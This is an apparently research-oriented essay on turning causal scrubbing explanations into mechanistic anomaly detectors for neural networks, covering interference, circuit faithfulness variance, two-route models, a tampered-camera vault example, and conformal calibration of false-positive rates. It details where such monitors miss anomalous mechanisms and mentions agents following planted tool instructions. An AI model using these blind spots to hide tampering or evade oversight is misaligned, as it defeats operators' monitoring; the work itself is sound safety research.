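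As an invented example, let $a$ and $b$ be 1, and let each feature be 0 on 99% of inputs and either 10 or −10 on the rest. Setting $c$ and $d$ to 1 and $e$ to 0 is close to the best the model can do. Its answer is then exactly right unless both features are nonzero, which happens on one input in 10,000. If both are 10, the model gives 400 instead of 200. If one is 10 and the other −10, it gives 0 instead of 200. The average squared error is 4, compared with 99 for the best model that ignores one feature.

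Redwood's proposed explanation for this model keeps the squared terms and treats the interference as noise, so scrubbing takes the interference from a random donor. One donor in 10,000 contributes an error of 200 or −200. The average squared error is still 4, and the explanation recovers all of the loss.

But the errors now occur on different inputs. When both features are present, the scrubbed output is almost always 200, the correct answer, while the model's real output is 400 or 0. Occasionally, the donor causes an error on an ordinary input. Testing each input with many donors would show that these errors are rare accidents. It would not remove the mismatch on inputs with both features, because there the model's own output is wrong. An explanation can therefore be correct and recover the full loss but still fail on normal inputs. In a network with thousands of features sharing neurons,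 such collisions would probably be much more common.

Redwood regards the result as a success. The model does represent both features in one neuron, without correcting for the interference. If it had exploited some relationship between the features, this explanation would not have reproduced its loss. The approach requires the interference to be unstructured, because if a model actively compensated for it, the explanation would have to describe the compensation.

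The expected loss also depends on how a researcher writes the noise. Suppose the researcher splits $2cd\,x_1x_2$ into two equal terms and gives each its own donor. The model is the same, but the average of two independent samples varies less than one sample, so with the numbers above, the expected loss falls from 4 to 2. The same dilution raised the parenthesis checker's score, and it allows an explanation to omit something that helps the real model.

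Readers of *Practical Pitfalls* argued about whether noise makes a mismatch between the original and scrubbed outputs acceptable. One proposed measuring the divergence between them. The reply was that researchers sometimes want to explain an average, such as why a model does well on validation data, to predict whether it will also do well on a new distribution. Random interference would make the explanation look bad without affecting that prediction. So would a heuristic that fires on some inputs but doesn't change average performance.

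The first reader was not persuaded, arguing that removing the discarded parts should change nothing if they don't affect the outputs. If they do affect the outputs, researchers should want to know, because a leftover memorised circuit might add harmless noise on familiar data but ruin performance elsewhere. According to another comment, the preference for average loss was controversial even within the causal scrubbing team.

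For anomaly detection, the reader's argument is stronger for heuristics than for interference. A heuristic that barely matters on trusted data but dominates on a new input is what the detector should flag. Interference produces the same mismatch on harmless inputs, and the detector has no obvious way to distinguish the two cases by the size of the mismatch alone.

### How much real prompts vary

Variengien's scores for the name circuit in GPT-2 small varied widely between sentences. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found similar variation in the same circuit using mean ablation instead of causal scrubbing. The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit did better when the repeated name came first in the sentence than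 when it came second.

The circuit's published score of 87% comes from averaging the logit differences over all prompts and then dividing. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure. Miller and colleagues warn that when a circuit's scores vary this much, its average is at least partly the result of scores far above 100% offsetting scores below zero. This is another case of cancellation, here in a language model. They also found wide variation between prompts in the scores of another circuit, which completes Python documentation in a four-layer model.

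Some of the most extreme scores probably come from dividing by a very small number. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so no circuit had to fit several prompts at once, but the scores still varied greatly. Each score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, where the effect is how much the preference for the right answer changes between a corrupted prompt and the original. If the preference changes by 0.01 in the full model and by 0.21 in the circuit, the ratio is 21, which suggests a very poor match even though the two effects differ by only 0.2.

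The worst scores usually occurred on prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, and Wu and colleagues call this variation "largely benign". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem. Resampling the test prompts could move a circuit's score by a median of 5.6 percentage points, but by roughly 122 points on one version of a task where the denominator was nearly zero. An alarm can avoid this problem by using the raw difference between outputs instead of a ratio.

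The variation remains even without division. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared outputs directly using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. They tested three circuits, including one that completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. For each circuit, they paired every one of 1,000 prompts with every one of 1,000 donors, making a million pairs.

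| Circuit | Mean divergence | Standard deviation | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (names) | 5.15 | 1.70 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 1.45 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater than (years) | 2.09 | 1.04 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The prompts on which the name circuit does worst look ordinary. In one, Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The full model's top answer is "Tiffany", but the circuit's is "them". Many of the other bad cases involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be dormant in most contexts and become active when the object is romantic. If so, an alarm would correctly flag an unusual mechanism, but the input would be harmless.

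For the Python circuit, the donor caused many of the failures. Seven of the ten worst pairs used the same donor, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit often predicted "file" even though the word wasn't in the original prompt. A score from a single donor can therefore depend more on the donor than on the input.

Choosing donors that resemble the prompt reduces both the average divergence and its standard deviation, but outliers remain. When the researchers matched the place and object in the name task, the worst case was more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The circuit for years was more robust, and its top answer was the same as the full model's even on its ten worst pairs.

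Rephrasing a prompt may disrupt an explanation more than changing the names in it. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for matching verbs to subjects fell into two groups, depending on the sentence template, and the groups had almost no overlap. So an explanation found on one template might fail on a harmless sentence with the same meaning.

But different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences, using groups of tokens that differed in how common they were in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but those connections mostly worked just as well on the other groups of tokens. In all but the smallest of the five models, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The study varied how common the tokens were, not how the sentences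 were phrased, so it doesn't rule out separate mechanisms for separate templates. It does mean that testing a circuit's outputs on the new template is better evidence than comparing lists of connections.

An explanation's level of detail also affects which errors an alarm is likely to make. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, with circuits made of individual neurons. The component circuits are consistent within a task but not specific to it, since removing a task's own circuit reduces accuracy about as much as removing another task's circuit. An explanation that keeps such general-purpose components could also account for outputs produced in unfamiliar ways, and the alarm would then miss them. The neuron circuits are more specific but much less consistent within a task, and that inconsistency would make false alarms more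 likely.

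## A model with two routes to the same output: what the signal catches and misses

Causal scrubbing normally draws the reference input and its donors from the same dataset, but an anomaly detector has to test inputs from outside that dataset. A natural way to adapt the method is to use the new input as the reference and take every donor from trusted data. The detector computes the value of each interpreted feature on the new input, finds trusted inputs with matching values, and runs the network on their activations. It then compares this scrubbed output with the model's real output on the new input.

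The scrubbed run uses only activations from trusted inputs. The new input contributes only the values of the features that, under the explanation, feed directly into the output. After that, the procedure matches trusted inputs only with each other. The scrubbed output is therefore what the network produces from trusted activations with the same interpreted features, so a mechanism that is never active on trusted data can't contribute to it.

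This also helps with running time. The algorithm visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, and Redwood Research acknowledges that in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph. Repeating the scrubbed runs for every new input would take a lot of compute. But because a new input contributes only a few feature values, operators could do the runs in advance, once for each combination of values, and store the results. This is practical only if there aren't too many combinations.

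### Two routes

Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature A, feature B, or both are true, and 0 otherwise. One part of the network detects A, another detects B, and a final step combines them. On trusted data, A is true half the time and B is never true. The explanation is that the output depends only on the part that detects A. Causal scrubbing tests this by swapping the B part's activations between trusted inputs, but those activations are all the same "off" signal, so no output changes and the explanation recovers 100% of the loss.

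| A | B | Real output | Scrubbed output | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0 | 0 | No |
| True | False | 1 | 1 | No |
| False | True | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| True | True | 1 | 1 | No |

When only B is true, the donors for the A part must be inputs where A is false, and the B part takes its activation from a random trusted input, where B is false. The scrubbed output is then 0 while the real output is 1, so the detector flags the input even if nobody knew that the second route existed.

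When both features are true, the second route is active, but the detector misses it because A alone is enough to produce the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that counterfactual methods, which judge a cause by what happens without it, do not handle several independently sufficient causes well and can miss some of them entirely. Here, if either cause is removed, the other still produces the output.

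How serious this is depends on what the features represent. Suppose A means that the diamond is in the vault and B means that someone has doctored the cameras. When both are true, the diamond is still safe, and the model would have predicted the same images without the tampering. If the thief then takes the diamond, only B is true and the alarm goes off. But operators who wanted to know about the tampering before the theft would get no warning.

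A finer measure of the output can reveal the second route. Suppose the model outputs a log-odds score that starts at −2 and rises by 4 for each active route. The score is 2 with A alone (a probability of 88%) and 6 with both routes (99.8%). The model gives the same answer in both cases, but with both routes active its score is 4 points higher than the scrubbed score, the same gap as when B acts alone. A detector that compares log-odds would therefore flag both the input where B acts alone and the input where both routes are active. In probabilities, the gap is 76 percentage points for the first input and only 12 for the second, so a detector that compares probabilities might flag the first and miss the second.

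Operators could instead monitor the B part directly and flag any activation outside its trusted range. That would catch both inputs without needing an explanation, but it is ordinary anomaly detection on activations, and it would also flag unusual activity that doesn't affect the output.

### Explanations that never fail

The alarm in this example works because the explanation leaves B out. Suppose the researchers had correctly described the model's final step as a single node computing "A or B". On an input where only B is true, the interpreted value is "true", so the donor can be any trusted input with the same value. All of those inputs have A true, so the scrubbed output is 1, the same as the real output. The description is accurate on every input and recovers 100% of the loss, but it can't detect the second route.

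In the extreme case, an explanation treats every part of the network as important and every detail of its activation as relevant. No two inputs are then interchangeable, so each input's only donor is itself. A commenter on the Redwood Research post called this the null hypothesis, the position of someone who knows nothing about the model. It recovers 100% of the loss. If a new input can serve as its own donor, the scrubbed output always equals the real one and no input is flagged. If donors must be trusted inputs, no new input has a donor. High loss recovered therefore does not guarantee that an explanation can be used to detect anything.

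Less extreme explanations can have the same weakness, because scrubbing doesn't alter any unnecessary parts they include. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to published circuits, including one for whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts. For two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well they approximated the model. An anomalous mechanism that ran through those edges might not trigger an alarm built on the full circuit.

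Redwood Research prefers specific explanations, other things being equal, but has no settled way to reward them. It suggests setting a limit on how far an explanation may reduce entropy, a measure of randomness in bits. The more swaps an explanation allows, the more random the mixture of inputs that enters the network. Causal scrubbing makes that mixture as random as possible while giving each node of the interpretation graph its usual distribution of inputs.

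The two-route model shows how a budget could work. Suppose each trusted input is two independent fair coin flips, A and an irrelevant bit. Scrubbing needs three copies of the input: one for the correct label, one for the part that detects A, and one for the part that detects B.

| Explanation | Entropy of the three copies | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters | 6 bits | 0 |
| Only A matters | 5 bits | 1 |
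| The final step computes "A or B" | 3 bits | 3 |
| Everything matters, so no swaps | 2 bits | 4 |

If nothing matters, the copies are independent and have 2 bits each. If only A matters, two of the copies must agree on A, which reduces the total by 1 bit. If no swaps are allowed, all three copies are identical. A budget of 1 bit would therefore allow only the one of these three explanations that works as an alarm.

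Researchers would still have to decide how large the budget should be, and an accurate explanation of a complicated behaviour might need a large one. Redwood Research mentions the idea only briefly and says it hasn't thought much about the problem. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark of four tasks and five models, rewards specificity in another way, by favouring methods that find the relevant causal pathways precisely and concisely. But a concise explanation can still name the wrong feature, and a budget can't distinguish between two features that take the same number of bits to specify.

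### Features that always occur together

On trusted data, the diamond is in the vault exactly when the camera shows it. Suppose one explanation of an activation is that it represents "the diamond is there", and another is that it represents "the camera shows a diamond". Both explanations sort the trusted inputs into the same groups, so they permit the same swaps and get the same score on every trusted input. Comparing their scores on individual trusted inputs therefore can't distinguish them any better than comparing their averages.

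The two explanations give different results when a thief takes the diamond and doctors the camera. Under "the diamond is there", the feature is false, so the donors come from trusted cases without a diamond and the scrubbed output contradicts the model's prediction. Under "the camera shows a diamond", the feature is true, so the donors show a diamond and the detector accepts the input.

The explanation that would work is also harder to use, because the detector has to compute the interpreted feature on the new input to find donors. Whether the camera shows a diamond is easy to compute, but a program that could reliably determine whether the diamond is there during a burglary would make the alarm unnecessary.

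An unlabelled circuit avoids this step because the detector can keep the circuit's own activations on the new input and resample everything else. But an automated search still has to find the right circuit. In an online discussion of mechanistic anomaly detection, a reader asked about a model that had learned to simulate the camera, or a human watching it, instead of predicting whether the diamond was there. The reader suspected that the search would return the simulator's circuit, especially if the simulator was easier to learn. Good interpretability tools might reveal suspicious features in such a circuit, the reader said, but they hoped to avoid relying on those tools.

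The researcher who replied agreed that this was an important difficulty and distinguished two uses of an alarm. In the first, operators are happy to flag anything that differs from the trusted data. If people can confirm with enough effort that no tampering occurred, they may be able to collect trusted data that covers almost everything the model normally encounters. In the second, the alarm has to let some unfamiliar inputs pass, including cases too complex for people to check even with AI assistance. The researcher thought this use needed something more, such as interpretability or a training method that made the detector generalise correctly from easy cases to hard ones. Such a training method would depend on assumptions about what networks tend to learn, but the researcher considered it at least more promising than hoping ordinary training would produce a model that reports the truth.

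A second sensor might help. According to ARC, the problem doesn't seem fixable with a single sensor, because "the normal reason the camera shows a diamond" doesn't identify one point on the causal path to the image. Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. We then have to explain why the camera and the plate both look undisturbed. If we trace the two signals back through their causes, they first meet at the fact that the diamond is safe. "The camera shows a diamond" is no longer an adequate explanation, because it doesn't account for the plate.

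ARC hopes this would also prevent a type of false alarm. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted data, an AI that cleverly stops a robber produces normal readings for a new reason, and a simple detector would flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. With two sensors, the defence still produces normal readings by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a robber who tampers with the camera and the plate produces them whether or not the diamond is safe. ARC found the approach plausible for simple kinds of explanation but mostly set it aside until it had settled how its explanations would work.

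### Is the input wrong, or the explanation?

A false explanation can also raise an alarm when the model is behaving normally. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model that takes two input bits, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and copies $X_1$ to its output. It considers only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The post argues that $X_1$ clearly causes the output and $X_2$ is irrelevant, but that causal abstraction does not capture this difference.

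Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one, such as a neural network. Roughly, the simple model is valid if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) develops the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability methods, including causal scrubbing.

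The puzzle's simple model is a chain of three variables, $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$, each a copy of the one before. $Y_1$ represents the irrelevant bit $X_2$, $Y_2$ represents the intermediate step, which really copies $X_1$, and $Y_3$ represents the output. On the input (0, 0), forcing the intermediate step to 1 changes the output to 1 in both models, while the starting bit stays at 0. The other checks also pass, so the simple model is valid on this input even though it identifies the wrong cause. It fails on (1, 0), where it predicts 0 but the real model outputs 1.

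Suppose a detector used the explanation that the intermediate step represents $X_2$. On (1, 0), the only trusted donor with $X_2 = 0$ is (0, 0), so the scrubbed output is 0. The real output is 1, so the detector flags the input, even though the model has copied $X_1$ as it always does. The explanation was wrong about the model from the start, but the error first showed up on this input.

One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. For any explanation that fits a finite dataset, one can construct a model that behaves identically on that dataset and differently on one further input. The post's author agreed that this was unsurprising, but said the main point was that the explanation misdescribes the mechanism even on the original two inputs. Another commenter wanted to allow explanations that hold only for typical inputs, as long as they state their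 conditions (here, $X_1 = X_2$). The author agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation describe the mechanism well.

Stating the condition under which the explanation applies would at least make the warning more accurate. The detector could report that (1, 0) doesn't meet the condition, instead of reporting that the model used an unusual mechanism. But operators would still have to investigate every input that broke the condition, as they would with an ordinary anomaly detector.

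They could also check whether another explanation with the same score on trusted data accounts for the new output. In the puzzle, the explanation based on $X_1$ does, which suggests a false alarm. But this check would also dismiss the flag on the doctored camera, because "the camera shows a diamond" fits the trusted data and accounts for the output. Christiano's rule of using the least favourable explanation would keep the flag in both cases. The scores on trusted data don't determine which policy is right.

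Additional swaps can sometimes settle it. If the researchers also claimed that the input bit $X_1$ was irrelevant to the intermediate step, causal scrubbing could take $X_1$ from one trusted input and $X_2$ from another. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) were equally common, half the outputs would be wrong, and the explanation would fail before anyone used it as an alarm. This works because the two features occupy separate parts of the input. In the vault example, the model computes both "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" from the same description of the scene and the planned actions, so there may be no way to swap one without the other.

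### When no trusted input matches

In ordinary causal scrubbing, a reference input always has at least one donor because it belongs to the dataset and matches itself, but a new input may have none. If the explanation of the two-route model treats B as an important feature, an input with B true needs a donor with B true. The trusted data contains no such input, so the scrubbed output is undefined.

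The detector could flag every input without a match. That would catch the second route, but it would also flag the harmless model that adds larger numbers than it saw in training, if the explanation refers to their exact values. Choosing the closest trusted value instead would avoid some of these alarms, but it would compare the model with an input on which it should give a slightly different answer. A third option is to keep the new input's own activation wherever there is no match. Any unusual information in that activation would then pass into the scrubbed run, making the detector least sensitive on the most unfamiliar inputs.

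Redwood Research uses a technique for numerical features that may be better. The researchers write a formula that predicts a component's activation from the input, then split the real activation into the prediction and the error. The explanation is that only the prediction matters. An alarm could calculate the prediction for the new input and take only the error from a trusted donor, so the donor wouldn't need to match the input exactly. But a formula fitted to trusted data may become inaccurate at larger values, which would produce a mismatch even if the model's mechanism hadn't changed.

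Rare values are a problem on trusted data too, because an input that is the only one in the dataset with a particular value has only itself as a donor. The swap then has no effect and doesn't test the claim. A reader of the Redwood Research post suggested also making swaps that should change the behaviour and checking that they do. One of the researchers replied that they had considered similar ideas, but that such a swap might make the model operate so far from normal that a correct explanation would fail.

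### Information the model doesn't have

The interpretation graph can compute things that the model can't, which is why the false explanation in the hash game scored so well. The model answers "I don't know" to hard questions, but causal scrubbing used the correct answers to choose donors.

Suppose we extend the game so that the model finds an answer key and uses it to answer one hard question correctly. Under the true explanation, the donors for a hard question are all hard questions, so the scrubbed output is always "I don't know" and the detector flags the copied answer. Under the false explanation, half the donors lead to the correct answer and half to "I don't know". The copied answer and a normal "I don't know" therefore each disagree with the scrubbed output half the time, so they get the same score and no threshold can separate them.

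Redwood Research suspects that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. It proposes letting an adversary add detail to an explanation and checking whether the predicted score changes considerably, an idea it credits largely to ARC. The combined explanation permits a swap only if the original and the adversary's addition both permit it. In the hash game, the adversary could add that the model distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. Hard questions would then have only hard donors, the expected score would fall to the real model's 0.25, and the difference would expose the false explanation.

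The adversary can't fix the alarm's other problems as long as it works only with trusted data. Adding "the diamond is there" to "the camera shows a diamond" doesn't change how the trusted inputs are grouped, so the score stays the same. Adding B to the explanation of the two-route model also has no effect, because B is never true in the trusted data. And the adversary can't affect an explanation that permits no swaps, since further detail can only forbid swaps. Adversarial checking would therefore need to be combined with something like the entropy budget.

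The remedy is also incomplete. Researchers often rewrite a network as a different graph that computes the same function, and the adversary may want a rewrite that is incompatible with the original explanation. For example, one explanation might split an activation into two numbers, $p$ and $q$, while the other splits it into $p + q$ and $p - q$. Swapping $p$ alone changes both the sum and the difference, so a single swap in one graph doesn't correspond to a single swap in the other. Redwood Research has no general way to combine explanations whose graphs are incompatible. It calls this "a pretty bad problem" because such rewrites seem very important in practice, and it reports that ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for a while without solving it.

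## From a scrubbed score to a test with a known false-positive rate

Even on a normal input, the scrubbed output rarely matches the model's real output exactly, so an alarm needs a rule for how much mismatch is too much. Trusted inputs can supply one. If operators score many of them in the same way as the new input, they can see whether the new score is unusually high. The scoring adapts causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published as a measurement over a whole dataset. Turning the scores into a test with a known false-positive rate takes only standard statistics. The procedure has five steps:

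1. Set aside a calibration set of $n$ trusted inputs that play no part in finding the explanation and never serve as donors.
2. Scrub each calibration input $K$ times, with donors from the remaining trusted data, and average the mismatch between the scrubbed and real outputs. This average is the input's score.
3. Score the new input in the same way, with the same $K$.
4. Count how many calibration scores are at least as large as the new one.
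5. Flag the input if that count is low enough for the chosen false-positive rate.

### Scoring one input

Let $f(x)$ be the model's real output on input $x$, and let $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ be the outputs of $K$ scrubs with different random donors. The per-input score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(f(x), f_k(x)\big),$$

where $d$ measures the mismatch for one scrub. The choice of $d$ determines what the alarm can notice.

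The score $d$ could be the change in loss, if operators have the correct label. This can miss a change in the output that leaves the loss the same, but it allows a one-sided test. If $d$ is the scrubbed loss minus the real loss, only inputs on which the model does better than the explanation predicts get high scores, which is close to what Westover proposed.

It could also be the change in one number, such as the log-odds of "yes" or the gap between the scores of two names. This needs no label and detects a shift even when the answer stays the same, but it misses any other change in the output. If scrubbing makes a language model score "them" above both names, the gap between the names may not change.

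The broadest measure is the change in the whole predicted distribution, usually the KL divergence. It also responds to changes unrelated to the behaviour of interest, and it can become very large when a single donor makes the scrubbed model assign almost no probability to a word that is likely under the real model. Wu and colleagues reported numerical problems with the KL divergence and used differences in probability instead.

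Because the donors are random, scoring the same input twice gives two different results. If the mismatch has standard deviation $\sigma$ across scrubs, the average over $K$ independent scrubs has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, so averaging 100 scrubs reduces this noise to a tenth.

Suppose a scrub contradicts the model's yes-or-no answer 10% of the time on every normal input and 90% of the time on every anomalous one. An alarm that scrubs once and flags any contradiction has a false-positive rate of 10% and detects 90% of anomalies. If it scrubs ten times and flags inputs with at least five contradictions, the false-positive rate falls to 0.16% and it detects 99.99% of anomalies. But extra scrubs only remove the noise from the choice of donors. If the explanation fits some normal inputs worse than others, their scores will still differ however large $K$ is.

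### Comparing the score with trusted inputs

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method for turning any such score into a test. Their scores are low for suspicious inputs. With the direction reversed, because a large mismatch is suspicious here, the conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

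where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the calibration inputs and # means "the number of". The alarm flags $x$ if $p(x)$ is at most $\alpha$, the false-positive rate that the operators are willing to accept. With 999 calibration inputs and $\alpha = 1\%$, it flags an input if at most nine calibration scores are as large as the new one.

The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and a normal new input to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this. The proof takes a few lines:

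- Put the new score together with the calibration scores. For each of the $n+1$ inputs, count how many of the scores are at least as large as its own, including its own. The new input's count divided by $n+1$ is its p-value.
- At most $k$ inputs can have a count of $k$ or less. Among those inputs, take the one with the lowest score. All the others score at least as high, so if there were more than $k$ of them, its count would be more than $k$.
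- By exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. The probability that its count is $k$ or less is therefore at most $k/(n+1)$.

Taking $k$ to be $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down, gives

$$\Pr[\,p(x) \le \alpha\,] \;\le\; \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The proof holds regardless of what the score measures or how good the explanation is. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) makes the same point about anomaly detectors in general.

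With $n$ calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which occurs when the new score is higher than every calibration score. A test at 1% therefore needs at least 99 calibration inputs, and a test at one in a million needs at least 999,999. This is why Xu remarks that a million trusted examples should allow a false-positive rate of about one in a million. Scoring a million examples at 100 scrubs each would take 100 million scrubbed runs.

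### When there is only one calibration set

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets as well as new inputs, but operators normally use one calibration set for a long time. If its highest scores happen to be lower than usual, the alarm will go off too often for as long as they use it.

Bates and colleagues use an earlier result to show that, if there are no ties, the true false-positive rate varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. For $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, this is Beta(10, 990), which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About 90% of calibration sets give a rate between 0.5% and 1.6%, and about 7% give a rate above 1.5%. The relative spread is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so low false-positive rates need much larger calibration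 sets to be equally reliable.

Operators can ask for more confidence by setting a stricter threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, does this for detectors that read the activations of language-model agents. The method picks a threshold for which the true rate stays below $\alpha$ with a chosen level of confidence $1-\delta$. With 999 calibration inputs and 95% confidence, an operator who wants at most 1% false alarms has to flag only scores above the fifth-highest calibration score, instead of the tenth-highest. The expected false-positive rate is then 0.5%. The smallest calibration set for which any such threshold exists has

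$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

| False-positive rate | Calibration inputs needed on average | Needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |

These are minimums. With so few inputs, the alarm flags only scores higher than the highest calibration score, and it may miss most anomalies.

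Gao's threshold applies to one value of $\alpha$ chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, with probability $1-\delta$ over calibration sets, they are valid at every $\alpha$ at once. The adjustment raises every small p-value. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. An operator who wanted to flag inputs at $\alpha = 0.1\%$ would need more calibration data.

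*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares an average guarantee with a high-confidence one on language model outputs. The high-confidence version detected fewer wrong answers, as expected from its stricter threshold.

### Ten anomalies in a million inputs

Even a correctly calibrated test can produce far more false alarms than detections when anomalies are rare. Suppose a model processes a million inputs, ten of which are anomalous. A test with a 1% false-positive rate that detects 90% of anomalies will flag nine anomalies and about 10,000 normal inputs, so investigators will have to look at roughly 1,100 normal inputs for each anomaly they find.

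Bringing the false alarms down to ten would take a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and so at least 99,999 calibration inputs. The test would also have to keep detecting anomalies at that much stricter threshold, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee this. Gao tested a detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools whose results contain planted instructions. The detector had an AUROC of 0.92 at predicting whether the agent would carry them out. At a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. (The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the AUROC treats each attempt separately, while a case consists of up to ten attempts.)

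Operators could reduce the workload by using two tests. Keenan and colleagues imagine a low-compute monitor that catches most candidates and passes them to a more compute-intensive detector for confirmation. If the second test had a 1% false-positive rate on the normal inputs that reached it, about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain. But normal inputs that score highly on the first test may well score highly on the second, so operators would have to calibrate the second test on trusted inputs that the first one flags. If the first test flags 1% of trusted inputs, collecting 999 flagged ones would take about 100,000 trusted inputs.

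Another approach is to limit the share of alarms that are false instead of the share of normal inputs that set one off. To keep the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs at or below $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $iq/m$, and flags the first $i$ inputs. Bates and colleagues proved that this works with conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

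This procedure still needs a lot of calibration data. With $q = 10\%$, it can flag ten inputs in a batch of a million only if the tenth-smallest p-value is at most one in a million, which again requires at least 999,999 calibration inputs.

### From loss recovered to false alarms

An alarm could work without calibration by scrubbing each input once and flagging any disagreement between the scrubbed and real answers. Its false-positive rate would depend on the quality of the explanation. In an idealised case, the rate follows from the loss recovered, though this derivation is an illustration, not a published result.

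Suppose a classifier gives yes-or-no answers, is always right on trusted data, and gives every answer with the same confidence, whether or not the network is scrubbed. Every right answer then has loss $a$, and every wrong answer has a larger loss $b$. Let $q$ be the share of inputs with the label "yes".

When researchers shuffle the labels, an input's new label differs from the model's answer if one is "yes" and the other is "no", which happens with probability $2q(1-q)$. If scrubbing changes the answer on a share $D$ of inputs, the model is wrong on exactly those inputs. This gives

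$$L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{original}} = 2q(1-q)(b-a), \qquad L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{original}} = D(b-a).$$

Putting both into the definition of loss recovered, $R$, cancels $a$ and $b$:

$$R = 1 - \frac{D}{2q(1-q)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D = (1-R)\cdot 2q(1-q).$$

In the parenthesis checker's dataset, 26% of strings are balanced, so $q = 0.26$ and $2q(1-q)$ is about 0.385.

| Loss recovered | Normal inputs that a single scrub flags |
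|---|---|
| 72% | 10.8% |
| 84% | 6.2% |
| 88% | 4.6% |
| 97.4% | 1% |
| 99.9997% | about 1 in a million |

The formula implies that an explanation that recovers 88% of the loss would flag 46,000 of every million normal inputs. The real checker did worse than the formula predicts. About 18% of scrubs contradicted the model under the explanation that recovered 72% of the loss, compared with a predicted 10.8%. The formula assumes that the scrubbed network's errors are as confident as the ones created by shuffling, but the scrubbed network's errors had an average loss of about 7 instead of 11, so it took more errors to produce the same total loss.

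With repeated scrubs, how the disagreements are distributed across inputs matters more than how many there are. Suppose the loss recovered is 72% and the formula holds exactly, so that 10.8% of scrubs disagree with the model. If every normal input has a 10.8% chance of disagreement on each scrub, ten or twenty scrubs are enough to separate normal inputs from anomalies on which nearly every scrub disagrees.

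At the other extreme, 10.8% of normal inputs disagree on every scrub and the rest never do. More scrubs don't help, because the inputs that disagree already have the highest possible score. If the calibration set has the same proportion of them, no new input can have a p-value below about 0.108, and a test at the 1% level never flags anything. A reader cannot tell from the 72% alone which of these explanations they have.

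Real explanations probably fall between the two. The circuits for names and Python documentation failed repeatedly on particular prompts and donors, which suggests that failures are at least somewhat concentrated. A finer score, such as the difference in log-odds, would help if anomalies produce larger differences than the normal inputs on which the explanation fails. Calibration can't create that gap between anomalies and normal failures. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of false-positive control for language models that classify phishing, found that calibration leaves the order of the scores unchanged and that tied scores remain tied.

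### A poor explanation misses anomalies

Calibration caps the false-positive rate for any explanation. If an explanation fits normal inputs badly, their scores are high, so the threshold is also high and anomalies must produce an even larger mismatch to be flagged. If the scores are unrelated to whether an input is anomalous, a test calibrated to a 1% false-positive rate detects at most about 1% of anomalies.

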